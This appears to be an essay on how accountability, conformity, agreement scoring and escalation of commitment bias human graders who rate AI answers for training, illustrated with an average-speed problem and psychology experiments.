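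Reading the answers raised the share of correct factual judgments from 63.3% to 80.0%. But across the factual and opinion rounds, people moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of cases, and were more likely to when it sounded unsure. Many had misread the position. People moved away from what they thought the AI had said in 12.2% of cases.

More confident answers weren't always more persuasive. Detailed answers in a plain tone changed beliefs the most, while emphatic ones moved people's estimates but were less effective at getting them to change sides. The plain tone was the model's default, so an answer can have an advantage over a hesitant one without being emphatic.

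The AI's certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received AI advice rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and about 5.6 when it wasn't. The difference is small, but the added confidence gives a grader slightly less reason to check.

### Which answer has the known odds?

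In the average-speed problem, suppose the plain answer now reads "120 km in 3 hours, so 40 km/h, though I may have misread the question." The polished answer still says 45 km/h and expresses no doubt. The grader hasn't done the divisions and expects a reviewer to look at the verdict.

If the grader picks 40 and it turns out to be wrong, the reviewer can point to the warning that the grader ignored. A grader who wrongly picks 45 has an excuse, because that answer used a familiar formula and gave no sign of trouble, so fear of blame favors the confident answer even though it is wrong.

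Strictly speaking, though, this isn't ambiguity aversion. Hedging lowers people's estimate of the chance that an answer is right, and any theory of choice predicts that they will prefer the answer they think is more likely to be right. To test for ambiguity aversion, experimenters would have to ask graders for these estimates and check whether accountable graders still avoid the hesitant answer when they think both answers are equally likely to be right.

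Ambiguity aversion could also work the other way and favor the hesitant answer. If that answer comes with a stated confidence of 70%, and the grader knows from experience that such figures are accurate, it is like the urn with the known mix. The confident answer gives no odds. A grader who wanted a defensible choice could then write that the first answer has a 70% chance of being right and that nobody knows the odds for the second. This seems unlikely with vague hedges such as "I may have misread", which don't give odds either.

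The gambling experiments suggest how large the effect might be. A student who turned down the bag with unknown odds, which paid €16, was treating its chance of winning as less than 47%, since 0.47 × €16 is about the same as 0.50 × €15. That is at least 3 percentage points below the other bag's 50%. In the DVD experiment, the students valued getting the right film at an average of €2.19. A student who valued it at that amount and paid 50 cents extra for the known odds was giving up the equivalent of 0.50 / 2.19, or 23 percentage points, in the chance of getting the right film.

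Suppose a grader guesses that one answer has a 70% chance of being right but has little idea how good that guess is, and is fairly sure that the other answer has a 60% chance. If the grader takes 3 points off the first answer for the uncertainty, it still comes out ahead. If the grader takes off 23 points, it drops to 47%, and the grader picks the second answer, which is less likely to be right by the grader's own estimate. Only a minority of the students paid 50 cents, even when the experimenter could judge them, so the larger penalty is probably not typical.

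### Unfamiliar arguments

A grader may also be unsure of the odds because the argument is strange. Suppose a third answer has headings and a confident tone and explains that the right average for equal distances is the harmonic mean:

2 / (1/30 + 1/60) = 40 km/h

This is correct, but a grader who has never heard of the harmonic mean can't say how likely the method is to be right, whereas they will recognize (30 + 60) / 2 as the usual way to calculate an average. If accountability makes graders avoid what they can't assess, it will push them toward the familiar formula here, even though the answer of 45 is no more polished than the correct one.

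The same caution would help graders with other errors. The two-page answer that weighted each speed by itself and got 50 km/h was also unfamiliar, and it was wrong. Avoiding unfamiliar arguments misleads graders mainly on questions where the obvious method fails, but developers probably care about those questions more than about most others.

Applying the urn results to arguments requires a large extrapolation. In the review of the replication plan, Jach notes that personality psychologists use "ambiguity" for anything complex, unfamiliar or insoluble, while the urn experiments use it for unknown probabilities. Jach's earlier research found little relation between people's attitudes to the two. White and Perfors note in *Ambiguity aversion in qualitative contexts* that most experiments use contrived bets for money, so it is largely unknown how far the preference extends beyond them. Even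 if graders do dislike unfamiliar proofs, that dislike may have little to do with the ambiguity aversion found in Ellsberg's urn experiments.

### Declining to give a verdict

When a grader has to mark a single answer right or wrong, ambiguity aversion doesn't favor either verdict. If the answer has an unknown chance p of being correct, marking it right has chance p of being the correct verdict, and marking it wrong has chance 1 − p. The grader knows neither number, so neither verdict offers known odds.

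If the form lets graders click "can't tell", declare a tie or give a middling score, an accountable grader has more reason to do so, because none of these is easy to prove wrong. This could help if a grader who can't check an answer in advanced physics passes it to somebody who can, instead of approving it on its looks. But graders could also use these options to avoid work, because "can't tell" is as easy to click on the average-speed problem as on the physics one. And if the developer discards the answers that graders decline to judge, the remaining verdicts will overstate how accurate graders are on difficult questions.

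When a grader can't tell whether an answer is right, saying so is better than giving a middling score, because a wrong answer that gets 3 out of 5 may count as half approved in training.

### Whether the reviewer knows the answer

The DVD experiment suggests that much of this depends on whether a reviewer can tell a wrong verdict from a right one. A reviewer who reads a grader's comments without knowing the correct answer is like the experimenter who didn't know which film the student wanted. The grader must still give sensible reasons, but has less to fear from a risky verdict that turns out to be wrong. Graders have more to fear if the developer mixes in questions with known answers and tells them so.

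Avoiding such questions for that reason would be a mistake. Graders can often improve their odds by thinking harder, unlike the students with the DVDs, who couldn't work out what was on the back of a card. When graders can't, fear of being shown to be wrong could push them toward whichever answer sounds most certain, unless the form lets them say that they don't know.

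## Agreeing with a known audience: the conformity experiments

Graders often know something about what their reviewers like, even when they can't tell whether a reviewer knows the right answer. They can then conform, shifting their stated judgment toward the reviewer's known view. Conformity can help when the reviewer has solved the problem, because a grader who wants to agree has a reason to solve it too. But a grader whose reviewer loves thorough, confident answers may approve one that is wrong.

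The best test of conformity under accountability is the 1989 experiment in which Tetlock and colleagues had people expect a taped discussion of their opinions. It tested a theory called the social contingency model, which predicts three responses:

- People who know the audience's views, and haven't yet taken a position, adopt a position the audience will accept. This saves them the work of weighing the arguments.
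- People who don't know the audience's views, and haven't yet taken a position, turn to preemptive self-criticism.
- People who have already taken a position don't want to look as if they lack the courage of their convictions. They turn to defensive bolstering, spending most of their thought on reasons why they were right.

### Four issues and four audiences

In the experiment, 325 people gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition at the University of California, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. One group expected no discussion. The other three expected to justify their opinions to another participant. Of these three, one knew nothing about that person's views, one read that the person was consistently liberal, and one read that the person was consistently conservative.

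Participants also had five minutes to write down their thoughts about the issues. Half did so before rating the policies on scales such as foolish to wise, and half afterwards. All of them knew about the discussion before they rated anything.

The researchers rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at certain crimes and the fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. A score of 5 required some explanation of how the two sides relate, such as when leniency is justified.

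| Order | Audience | Opinions (1–7, higher is more liberal) | Complexity of thoughts (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None | 4.80 | 1.56 |
| | Views unknown | 4.68 | 2.05 |
| | Liberal | 5.48 | 1.66 |
| | Conservative | 4.36 | 1.76 |
| Opinions first | None | 4.64 | 1.64 |
| | Views unknown | 4.50 | 1.39 |
| | Liberal | 4.71 | 1.32 |
| | Conservative | 4.67 | 1.47 |

People who thought first shifted toward their audience's views, by 0.68 points when the partner was liberal and 0.44 points when the partner was conservative. The smaller shift toward conservative views may reflect liberal opinion on campus, since participants listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones.

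An unknown audience led people who thought before giving their opinions to consider more sides of an issue. Their opinions were about the same as those of people with no audience, so they hadn't retreated to the middle of the scale to avoid sharp disagreement, a possibility Tetlock and colleagues had raised. But their average complexity score was still only about 2, so the increase means only that some of them noticed a second side.

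Among people who gave their opinions first, accountability instead made thoughts simpler. Complexity was 1.64 with no audience, 1.39 with an unknown audience and 1.32 with a liberal one. Taking a position first didn't cause this by itself, because people with no audience wrote equally complex thoughts in either order, but it did affect which thoughts they listed. With no audience, the mostly liberal participants listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts after giving their opinions and 1.75 before. People therefore gathered arguments for their own side even when they had nobody to answer to, and graders who fill in a comment box after giving a verdict may well do the same.

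### Why the missing shift matters

People who gave their opinions first hardly conformed. Their average opinions differed by 0.04 points between liberal and conservative audiences, compared with 1.12 points for people who thought first.

This surprised the researchers. Under the model, people have so much practice at agreeing with others that they do it almost automatically, and should therefore conform just as much without five minutes of thought as with it. Since they didn't, conformity in this experiment must have depended on something that happened during those five minutes.

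Tetlock and colleagues think that people prepared for the conversation by imagining how their partner saw each issue, and then partly adopted the partner's arguments that this brought to mind. The notes fit this explanation. People who expected a liberal partner listed, on average, 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones, while those who expected a conservative partner listed 1.49 and 0.93. When the researchers held these numbers constant, the audience's effect on opinions shrank but didn't disappear.

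But deliberate flattery also takes time, since someone who wants to please a partner could spend five minutes working out what to say and finding reasons for it. So the missing shift is good evidence against a reflex, but it doesn't show whether people were persuaded or calculating. Two details count somewhat against calculation. Participants were promised that their written thoughts would stay confidential, so they had no need to slant them. And socially anxious people, who presumably fear disapproval most, didn't shift more than others.

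In a 2017 interview in Government Executive, Tetlock said that people sometimes drift toward their audience's views without noticing, and sometimes shift on purpose and return to their own views once the audience has gone. The 1989 experiment didn't measure people's opinions again after the audience had gone, so it can't distinguish between these two kinds of conformity. Either kind leads graders to give the same verdicts, which a developer then uses to train a model.

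The first two predicted responses have more evidence behind them than the missing shift. In Tetlock's earlier experiment, published in 1983, people who knew their partner's views moved toward them but didn't think in more complex ways, while people who didn't know their partner's views thought in more complex ways but didn't move. The evidence for the missing shift comes from a single experiment in which about 40 people per group discussed politics.

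If this does carry over to grading, conscientious graders who stop to think about what the reviewer wants are the most likely to conform. Graders who rush might conform less, although they would make other mistakes. But I wouldn't rely on that, because unlike these participants, graders may judge hundreds of answers under the same guidelines, and by then they probably know what their audience likes without thinking about it.

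### Advertising staff and performance raters

Professionals can conform to an audience without being told what it wants, because they know what their bosses value. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied this with staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting. The staff first gave private opinions of 12 ads, then saw consumer research and predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied how informative the research was and whether the staff expected to be accountable for their predictions.

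Accountability led account and research staff, whose supervisors tend to favor numbers and analysis, to give the research more weight. Creative staff, whose department tends to favor empathy and personal judgment, gave it less weight when they were accountable. Accountability can therefore make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

Brown attributes the result to people favoring the way of deciding that their own department approves of. But people had chosen their departments long before the experiment. Creative staff may sincerely believe in personal judgment, and accountability may have made them hold to that belief more firmly. The 1989 experiment is better evidence of conformity because the researchers decided which audience each person got.

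*Do the Right Thing* also reports that accountable staff relied more on their own judgment when the research was uninformative. Accountable students in the dilution experiment did nearly the opposite, perhaps because experienced people are better at discounting useless information. But accountability made the staff more confident in their predictions whether or not the predictions were accurate, so a developer shouldn't treat an accountable grader's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

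Rating employees is closer to grading, because a rater judges finished work and can be wrong about it. In *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 undergraduates watched videos of four simulated subordinates in two sessions over two weeks. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the proportion of good and bad episodes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated the subordinates more accurately.

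That is direct evidence in favor of asking graders for written reasons. But in another condition, students learned that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low, and the accountable students gave more favorable ratings than the unaccountable ones. Both groups had received the same information, so that alone can't explain the difference.

Something similar could happen to a grader whose reviewer complains that their scores are too harsh. The complaint is a useful correction if the scores are too harsh, but if the model's answers deserve them, an accountable grader may start to pass more wrong answers.

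### Whom graders have to satisfy

Graders of AI answers can have at least four audiences: a reviewer, a reference answer, the other graders, and a client with known tastes.

OpenAI's contractors grade answers for a client whose preferences are written down. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how hundreds of them read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible answers. One of their guides defines an excellent answer as helpful, accurate, and clear, natural and suitably warm in style. The contractors also train the model to flatter users less, so not all of the client's preferences favor pleasing answers. Still, a grader who can't tell which of two answers is accurate can usually tell which is warmer, and can cite the guide to defend choosing it.

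The contractors have reviewers too. Drawing on documents and interviews, Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some contractors review the work of others, in projects that can include more than ten thousand people. Among other things, they check whether a grader has used AI to do the work. The signs include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and finishing very quickly. One contractor said that using AI is pretty much the one thing that gets people removed fast. A grader can avoid these signs by writing in a human style and taking enough time, without checking whether any answer is correct.

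Not everyone feels this pressure. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose.

The reviewer can also be a machine. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people judged whether an AI agent's actions leaked sensitive information and had to explain each judgment in writing. A language model scored how specific the reasons were. The researchers manually reviewed the work of people it often flagged and removed those whose work was poor. This probably catches people who write "looks good" every time, but a grader who picks 45 km/h in the average-speed problem can also give specific reasons.

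A reference answer is the easiest view for a grader to conform to. If it correctly gives 40 km/h, even a grader who has forgotten how to calculate averages will reject 45, which is what the developer wants. But every grader who trusts a wrong reference will repeat its mistake.

Audiences can also disagree, for example when the client likes warm, detailed answers and the reviewer only cares whether the number is right. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green et al. (2000) distinguish between evading such conflicts, by passing the buck or putting off the decision, and finding a complex compromise, which is harder. A grader could evade the conflict by clicking "can't tell". Compromise makes sense on a policy question, such as tuition, but not on a factual one, such as the speed of a car.

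### When conformity favors a polished wrong answer

Suppose the grader of the average-speed problem knows that the reviewer likes structured answers with full explanations, and expects the reviewer not to do the divisions. If the grader hasn't done them either, conforming means favoring the polished answer of 45. If the 1989 explanation is right, the grader may not feel any pressure to conform. Imagining how the reviewer will read the two answers draws the grader's attention to the headings and the formula, which then seem like good reasons to prefer 45.

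Conformity could affect even a grader who has done the divisions. The other biases lose most of their effect once a grader knows that the trip took three hours, because headings, decoys and a confident tone can't change that. But a grader who knows that 45 is wrong can still approve it to please someone. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants sometimes agreed with a group that was plainly wrong about the lengths of lines. It's unclear how often paid graders would go along with an obvious error. A reviewer who likes structure presumably doesn't want wrong answers, and a grader can point to the three hours if anyone objects.

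The danger is greater when graders can't check the answers, because they may then know only what the audience likes. Graders may often be in this position. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, and 87% said they regularly get tasks they lack adequate training for. Of those who work to an estimated time per task, more than half felt that it often isn't long enough to do the task accurately. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it may have attracted unhappy workers, but even a much lower figure would be a problem.

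One way to prevent conformity is to hide the audience's views. In a 1985 essay, Tetlock recommended research on structured debates between advisers in which leaders keep their views to themselves. AI developers can't hide everything, because graders need to know what to look for. But a reviewer can easily wait until the grader has given a verdict before revealing which answer they favor.

### Scoring graders by agreement

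Developers often don't know the right answers to the questions they give graders, so they compare graders with each other. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists two ways to validate graders' work, by checking their agreement with each other or with labels from the system's designers. It also raises the question of whether graders who give too many unexpected responses should be removed, and notes that existing projects handle such matters in strikingly different ways.

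Several recent research projects have used agreement to decide whose judgments count:

- For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), researchers looked at each grader's average agreement with others after every batch, along with the time spent. They inspected the work of unusual graders by hand and had other people redo about 360 responses.
- For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 writing experts scored texts by AI models. The five who had agreed most with the others then rechecked all the annotations that the researchers planned to release.
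- For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team could exclude graders for failing attention checks or for low agreement with others. It excluded one person and kept 46. Putting that person's 14 reviews back changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

These descriptions of quality control aren't experiments, so they don't show that agreement scoring changed anyone's verdicts. It can change them only if graders know or suspect that they are being scored this way. Even then, a grader who disagrees with the others on one question in fifty has little to fear from a check on average agreement.

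Suppose again that 40 out of 100 graders check the total time and reject 45 km/h, and the other 60 approve it. The developer pays a bonus whenever a grader's verdict matches that of another grader picked at random. A grader who has done the divisions and rejects 45 would get the bonus about 40% of the time, but could raise that to about 60% by approving it.

If 60 graders had checked instead, the bonus would favor the correct verdict. Agreement scoring therefore strengthens whatever most graders already do. It discourages carelessness on questions that most people get right, but when a polished mistake fools most people, it penalizes the few who noticed.

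*Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) analyzes this problem with game theory. In its example, a professor has teaching assistants grade exams and grades none herself. If the assistants expect a reward for agreeing, and each believes that the others favor neat handwriting or long words, they all have a reason to favor them too, even the assistants who know the subject.

Della Penna and Reid prove that a method based only on agreement can't always detect this. If the graders in one group all report the truth, those in another all report a shared prejudice, and the two sets of reports follow the same pattern, a developer who has only the reports can't tell the groups apart. The developer must either trust the prejudiced graders or reject the honest ones.

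The proof shows only that graders could settle on a shared prejudice. Honest reporting by the informed graders is also stable in this model, since nobody gains by deviating alone. Della Penna and Reid left to later experiments the question of which outcome real people reach. Their model also assumes that the prejudice carries no information about the right answer, but polish may carry a little.

### Mixing in questions with known answers

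Della Penna and Reid's remedy is to include some questions whose answers the developer knows. In their model, a small number is enough, because the developer can identify a few reliable graders and then use those graders to judge everyone else who graded the same material.

If the developer only pays a simple bonus, it may take more. Let m be the share of other graders who approve a wrong answer, and g the share of questions on which the bonus depends on the known answer instead of another grader's verdict. If graders can't tell which questions these are, the chances of getting the bonus are:

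- for approving the wrong answer: (1 − g)·m
- for rejecting it: g + (1 − g)·(1 − m)

Rejecting the wrong answer brings a higher expected reward when g is greater than (2m − 1) / (2m). If 60% of the other graders approve the wrong answer, the developer needs known answers for more than about 17% of the questions. If 90% approve it, that threshold rises to about 44%. A larger penalty for missing a known answer would lower both thresholds.

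Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study bonuses for graders who pass a test on golden questions. They argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like all the others. In an experiment with 90 graders, they compared these realistic questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Graders who got all the realistic questions right were more accurate on the rest of the task than graders who missed at least one, and this gap was wider than with the attention checks. The realistic questions were therefore better at identifying careful graders, but this doesn't show that they made anyone more careful.

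Liu and colleagues find their questions by using a reward model to pick the pairs of answers for which it is most certain which one people prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, its predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched people's actual choices more than 90% of the time. But the answer people prefer may not be the correct one. If people like polish, the reward model will have learned this, and some of the "known" answers may be the polished ones. The test would then enforce the prejudice it should detect. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts could filter the questions afterwards, which would help if the experts check whether the answers are correct.

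Other methods check graders without comparing them to the majority or to known answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe expert checks as the industry's usual method, but argue that they work poorly for preferences because people can legitimately differ. They propose measuring whether graders are consistent with themselves. This removes the pressure to agree with others, but a grader who always picks the longer answer would still score as perfectly consistent.

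*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a method called peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict somebody else's answer:

score = log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer)

The researchers applied this to AI models, but it is also relevant to human graders. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of graders will pick the polished answer whatever its merits. One more vote for it doesn't change that expectation, so the vote earns log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0. Suppose instead that a vote for the plain answer raises the expected chance that another grader also picks it from 10% to 30%. If the other grader picks it, the vote earns log 0.3 − log 0.1, or about 1.1. Following a taste that everybody can predict no longer earns a reward, but somebody has to estimate these probabilities well, which is hard.

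For questions of fact, testing graders on questions with known answers is probably the simpler solution, as long as the more polished answer is sometimes wrong. If it is always correct, graders who judge by polish will pass the test.

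## Defending a judgment already made: bolstering and escalation

Once people have committed to a judgment, having to justify it can lead to defensive bolstering, as it seems to have done in the 1989 conformity experiment. An audience adds to the pressure, because changing your mind in front of others means admitting a mistake.

A grader who has approved a polished wrong answer might keep defending it despite evidence that should have changed the verdict. Most of the relevant experiments involve money, and psychologists use them to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action.

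### Investing more in a failing choice

In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, participants learned how a company's earlier research investment had turned out and then invested more of its money. After bad news, they put more into the failing choice if they had made it themselves than if somebody else had. A person who thought only about future returns would treat the two cases alike, since the lost money is gone whoever lost it. Participants didn't know enough to tell which investment was best, so no single decision was clearly a mistake, and the evidence of bias is the difference between the two groups.

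Staw explained escalation in a 1981 review, which Tahmisoglu and Ganzetti summarize in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action*. People want to show themselves and others that their earlier decision made sense. They also expect others to value consistency, and this expectation has some basis. In one study, people gave the highest ratings to administrators who stuck to a policy and eventually succeeded.

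Fox and Staw (1979) tested the effect of pressure from others. Business students played administrators whose policy had produced bad results. The researchers varied how secure the job was and how strongly a skeptical board resisted the policy. Students given both an insecure job and a resistant board were the most likely to commit more money.

The result fits the idea that people escalate to protect their reputation, but there is another explanation. An administrator who will lose their job unless the policy recovers has little to lose by gambling the company's money on it, even if they don't believe in it. Similarly, a grader who fears losing work over a mistake may defend a verdict they know is wrong, and the developer then gets the same wrong verdict as if the grader believed it.

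### Six attempts to reduce escalation

Simonson and Staw (1992) compared six ways of getting people to stop putting money into a failing investment. Participants made an investment decision, learned that the investment was doing badly, and decided how much more to invest. The table follows the account by Pala, Vriens and Vennix in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

| What participants had to do or learned | Effect on further investment |
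|---|---|
| List the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No reduction |
| Set minimum targets, and change policy if the investment missed them | Reduced |
| Learned things meant to ease their worries about justifying themselves | Reduced |
| Learned that their decisions were a reliable sign of their abilities | No reduction |
| Learned that others would evaluate how they made their decisions | Reduced |
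| Learned that others would evaluate how well their first investment turned out | Increased |

The last two rows cover process accountability, which means having to justify how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability, which means having to answer for how it turned out. People who had to answer for the outcome had already seen their investment fail, so they could only look good if it recovered, while people who had to justify their process could pull out and still justify how they had decided.

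Listing pros and cons is a standard way to make people careful, but in the first row it did not make them invest less in a losing choice. More thought may therefore not solve the problem. People who want to defend a decision can presumably list its pros and cons without changing their minds.

Patil and colleagues suggest another reason process accountability might look better in experiments like this one. An interview about how people made their decisions may make them feel like valued contributors, while an interview about why they succeeded or failed may not. If so, part of the difference comes from how respected they felt.

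A more basic problem is that the experiment may not replicate. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt and records it as failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) kept as close as they could to the original materials and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They tried again with more people and a stronger manipulation, and again found no effect. The experiment therefore now provides little support for the claim that outcome accountability makes people cling to a failing choice.

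Attempts to replicate escalation have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's 1976 experiment with 365 people and found no escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. So personal responsibility may make people persist only in some circumstances.

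### Writing reasons before the bad news

Pala and colleagues' own experiment resembles grading in one respect, because every participant wrote down their reasons. Business students played a board member of a supermarket chain who strongly supported a plan to cut prices. They wrote a short paragraph on why the plan was good and then invested up to €1 million in it. After learning that the plan was doing badly, they decided how much more to invest.

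Students who got no help invested an average of about €774,000 the first time and €624,000 the second. Others received, along with the bad news, either a list of factors for the company to monitor or a diagram of how such factors affect each other. The second time, the list group invested about €489,000 and the diagram group about €433,000. Only the diagram group invested significantly less than the group with no help, and the list and diagram groups did not differ significantly from each other.

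Since everybody wrote the paragraph, the experiment can't show that writing it made people persist. But the bad news clearly didn't stop people who had just argued for the plan from supporting it. Giving them something specific to think about also seems to have helped, whereas the general instruction to list pros and cons in the 1992 experiment had not.

Commitment can also affect which information people look at. To measure this, Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, had students play a manager mentoring a trainee named Max Mayer. At each of up to eight stages, students saw an inbox of five or six messages, mostly with discouraging titles such as "Mayer's report still missing". They could open whichever messages they liked before deciding whether to keep him. Leaving aside neutral messages, the researchers scored each student's choices as

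bias = (negative available / positive available) × positive opened − negative opened

If an inbox has four negative messages and one positive one, a student scores 4 × 1 − 4 = 0 by opening all five. A student who opens the positive message and only one negative one scores 4 × 1 − 1 = 3, which indicates a preference for good news.

Some students believed they had chosen the trainee themselves, and some of these also expected to explain the quality of their decision process to an expert committee. Process accountability made students less biased in what they opened, but this benefit faded as continuing made them more committed. Process accountability also made them more willing to give up on the trainee, mainly in the later stages. The analysis covered only 76 students in three groups, so the details of timing are uncertain.

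An earlier study, *The de-escalation of commitment* (Moser, Wolff and Kraft, 2013), also found that people escalated less when they were told before deciding that they would answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. Participants' reasons for continuing also became less rational the longer they persisted. These results are hard to reconcile with the failed replication of the 1992 experiment, but none of them suggests that announcing process accountability early makes escalation worse.

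### A favorite before the verdict

In all of these experiments, people commit themselves by making a decision, but they can start defending an option earlier, as soon as it is slightly ahead. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* (Russo, Meloy and Wilks, 2000) found this in 90 auditors and 76 pharmaceutical salespeople.

In these studies, people usually read about two options one feature at a time. After each feature, they rate which option it favors and say which option is ahead. They distort the information if they rate a feature as more favorable to an option when that option is already ahead.

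*Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes–* (INFORMS, 2000) describes auditors who had to set priorities between two clients and salespeople who had to decide which of two doctors to visit on a short trip. Both groups also chose a restaurant for a business dinner and a dry cleaner for themselves.

Auditors and salespeople both distorted information substantially, and almost as much in professional decisions as in private ones. Auditors distorted it less than salespeople did. Accountability similar to a supervisor's review reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors.

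Russo and colleagues suggest that the auditors behaved as if they were always accountable, which could also explain the null results on auditors and dilution. If they are right, the result isn't encouraging for developers, because people who felt accountable all the time still distorted what they read. The auditors' smaller distortion can't be attributed to accountability either, because the researchers chose two very different professions and expected salespeople to distort more, since successful ones tend to have strong convictions.

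People also seem unaware that they are distorting information. They end up sincerely convinced, and supervisors who know less about the case may not be able to detect the distortion. So asking a grader to be honest about their reasons wouldn't help much, because the grader already believes those reasons.

A supervisor can also influence which option people favor early on. By 2002, audit firms were moving toward reviewing work in progress, so junior auditors learned a partner's view sooner. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002), auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Those who learned the partner's view before weighing the evidence distorted the evidence toward that view. A grader who sees a colleague's or an AI model's score before reading the answers could do the same.

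### Distortion and dilution can pull in opposite directions

Suppose a grader glances at the two answers to the average-speed problem and puts the chance that 45 km/h is right at 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The grader then notices three features that are equally common in correct and wrong answers. These should change nothing. But suppose the grader sees each one as 1.5 times as likely if the leading answer is correct. Then the odds become

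3/2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1, or an 84% chance that 45 is right

A grader who averages, as in the dilution example, would instead end up at (60 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4, or about 53%. That is almost undecided, even though the useless features are the same ones that make the other grader nearly certain.

The difference may depend on the task. In the dilution experiment, students made a prediction about a single person, while Russo and colleagues had people choose between two options. So dilution may be the bigger risk when a grader scores a single answer, and distortion when a grader compares two. This is a guess based on two quite different kinds of experiment, but developers could test it by giving graders the same answers singly and in pairs.

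Distortion can also lead a grader to give good evidence too little weight. Suppose the grader next notices that the answer ignores the extra time the car spends at the slower speed. If such a flaw is nine times as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the original odds of 3 to 2 should fall to 1 to 6, or a 14% chance that 45 is right. A grader who wants 45 to be right may dismiss the flaw as a minor simplification and treat it as only 1.2 times as common in wrong answers. The odds then fall only to 5 to 4, which still favors 45.

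### Why the first impression favors polish

Bolstering leads a grader to approve a wrong answer only if something else, such as polish, has already made the grader favor that answer. A grader who starts by doing the divisions will get 40 km/h and defend that just as firmly, which is what the developer wants.

Polish can give an answer an early lead because graders notice it first. They see headings and length before reading a word, and formulas almost as soon. The diagnostic evidence takes longer to find because the grader has to read the problem and work out the total time. By then, the grader may already favor the polished answer. Public voters lean only slightly toward longer and tidier answers, but a slight preference may be enough to distort how a grader interprets later evidence.

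Many people who see 30 and 60 in this problem think of 45 right away. The polished answer therefore has a second advantage besides its polish, because it matches the first guess of many graders, who would have to reject their own guess to reject the answer. A badly written answer of 45 would have the same advantage. So if graders approve the polished 45 in a test, the developer can't tell whether polish was the reason without also testing a plain 45.

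A hypothetical example shows when bolstering does harm. Suppose graders who recheck a judgment they haven't committed to change it half the time if it was wrong and a tenth of the time if it was right, and that commitment halves both rates.

| Graders out of 100 whose first impression is wrong | Wrong after a second look, not committed | Wrong after a second look, committed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 34 | 47 |
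| 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 10 | 14 | 12 |

In the first row, commitment leaves 13 more graders with the wrong answer. In the last row it helps slightly, because it keeps some of the many graders who started out right from switching to a wrong answer. At these rates, commitment has no net effect when one grader in six starts out wrong. That threshold depends on the assumptions, but the overall pattern shouldn't. The prediction is that accountable graders who must defend an earlier verdict will revise less in both directions, and that this will add errors mostly on questions where a polished answer or intuition misleads people at first.

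### When somebody objects to 45

Suppose a grader prefers the polished answer at first sight, selects it, and comments, "Clear structure, states the formula and explains each step." A reviewer replies that the car spent more time at 30 km/h than at 60.

A grader with no stake in the verdict might now work out the times. One who has already written in favor of 45 may instead look for a plausible reply, such as "Both legs are 60 km, so each speed should count equally." The legs are the same length, but counting the speeds equally is the original mistake. The grader has now made that mistake in their own words and has more to take back, so the objection may have left them more committed to 45 than they were after a first glance.

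The wording of the objection probably matters. "The times are different" lets a grader argue that the difference is unimportant. "At 45 km/h, how long would 120 km take?" has one answer, 2 hours and 40 minutes, which the grader can compare with the 3 hours that the trip took. In escalation experiments, people can always hope that a failing investment will recover. A grader who has done the calculation has no similar hope, because 120 divided by 3 is 40, not 45, so bolstering should mostly stop at that point. With a disputed legal or medical answer, it is much easier to keep hoping that the original judgment was right.

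Setting a limit in advance could make evidence harder to explain away. The 1992 participants who set minimum targets invested less after bad news. Graders could similarly write down, before reading the answers, what would make them reject one, which in this case might be "the speed doesn't fit the total time". They would then have to dismiss their own test to ignore the evidence, which is awkward. Boulding and colleagues (1997), as summarized by Pala and colleagues, found that giving managers better information did not reduce escalation, because the managers distorted it, and that stopping rules fixed in advance worked better.

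### Verdict first or reasons first

A form that asks for the comment before the verdict is preferable because it lets the grader discover a problem before committing to a verdict. But the experiment with auditors and salespeople suggests that this won't be enough. A grader can still favor 45 from the first glance and then write reasons for it.

Asking for reasons first also risks more conformity, because the people in the 1989 experiment who shifted toward a known audience's views were the ones who thought first. So this order seems best when the grader can't guess which answer the reviewer prefers.

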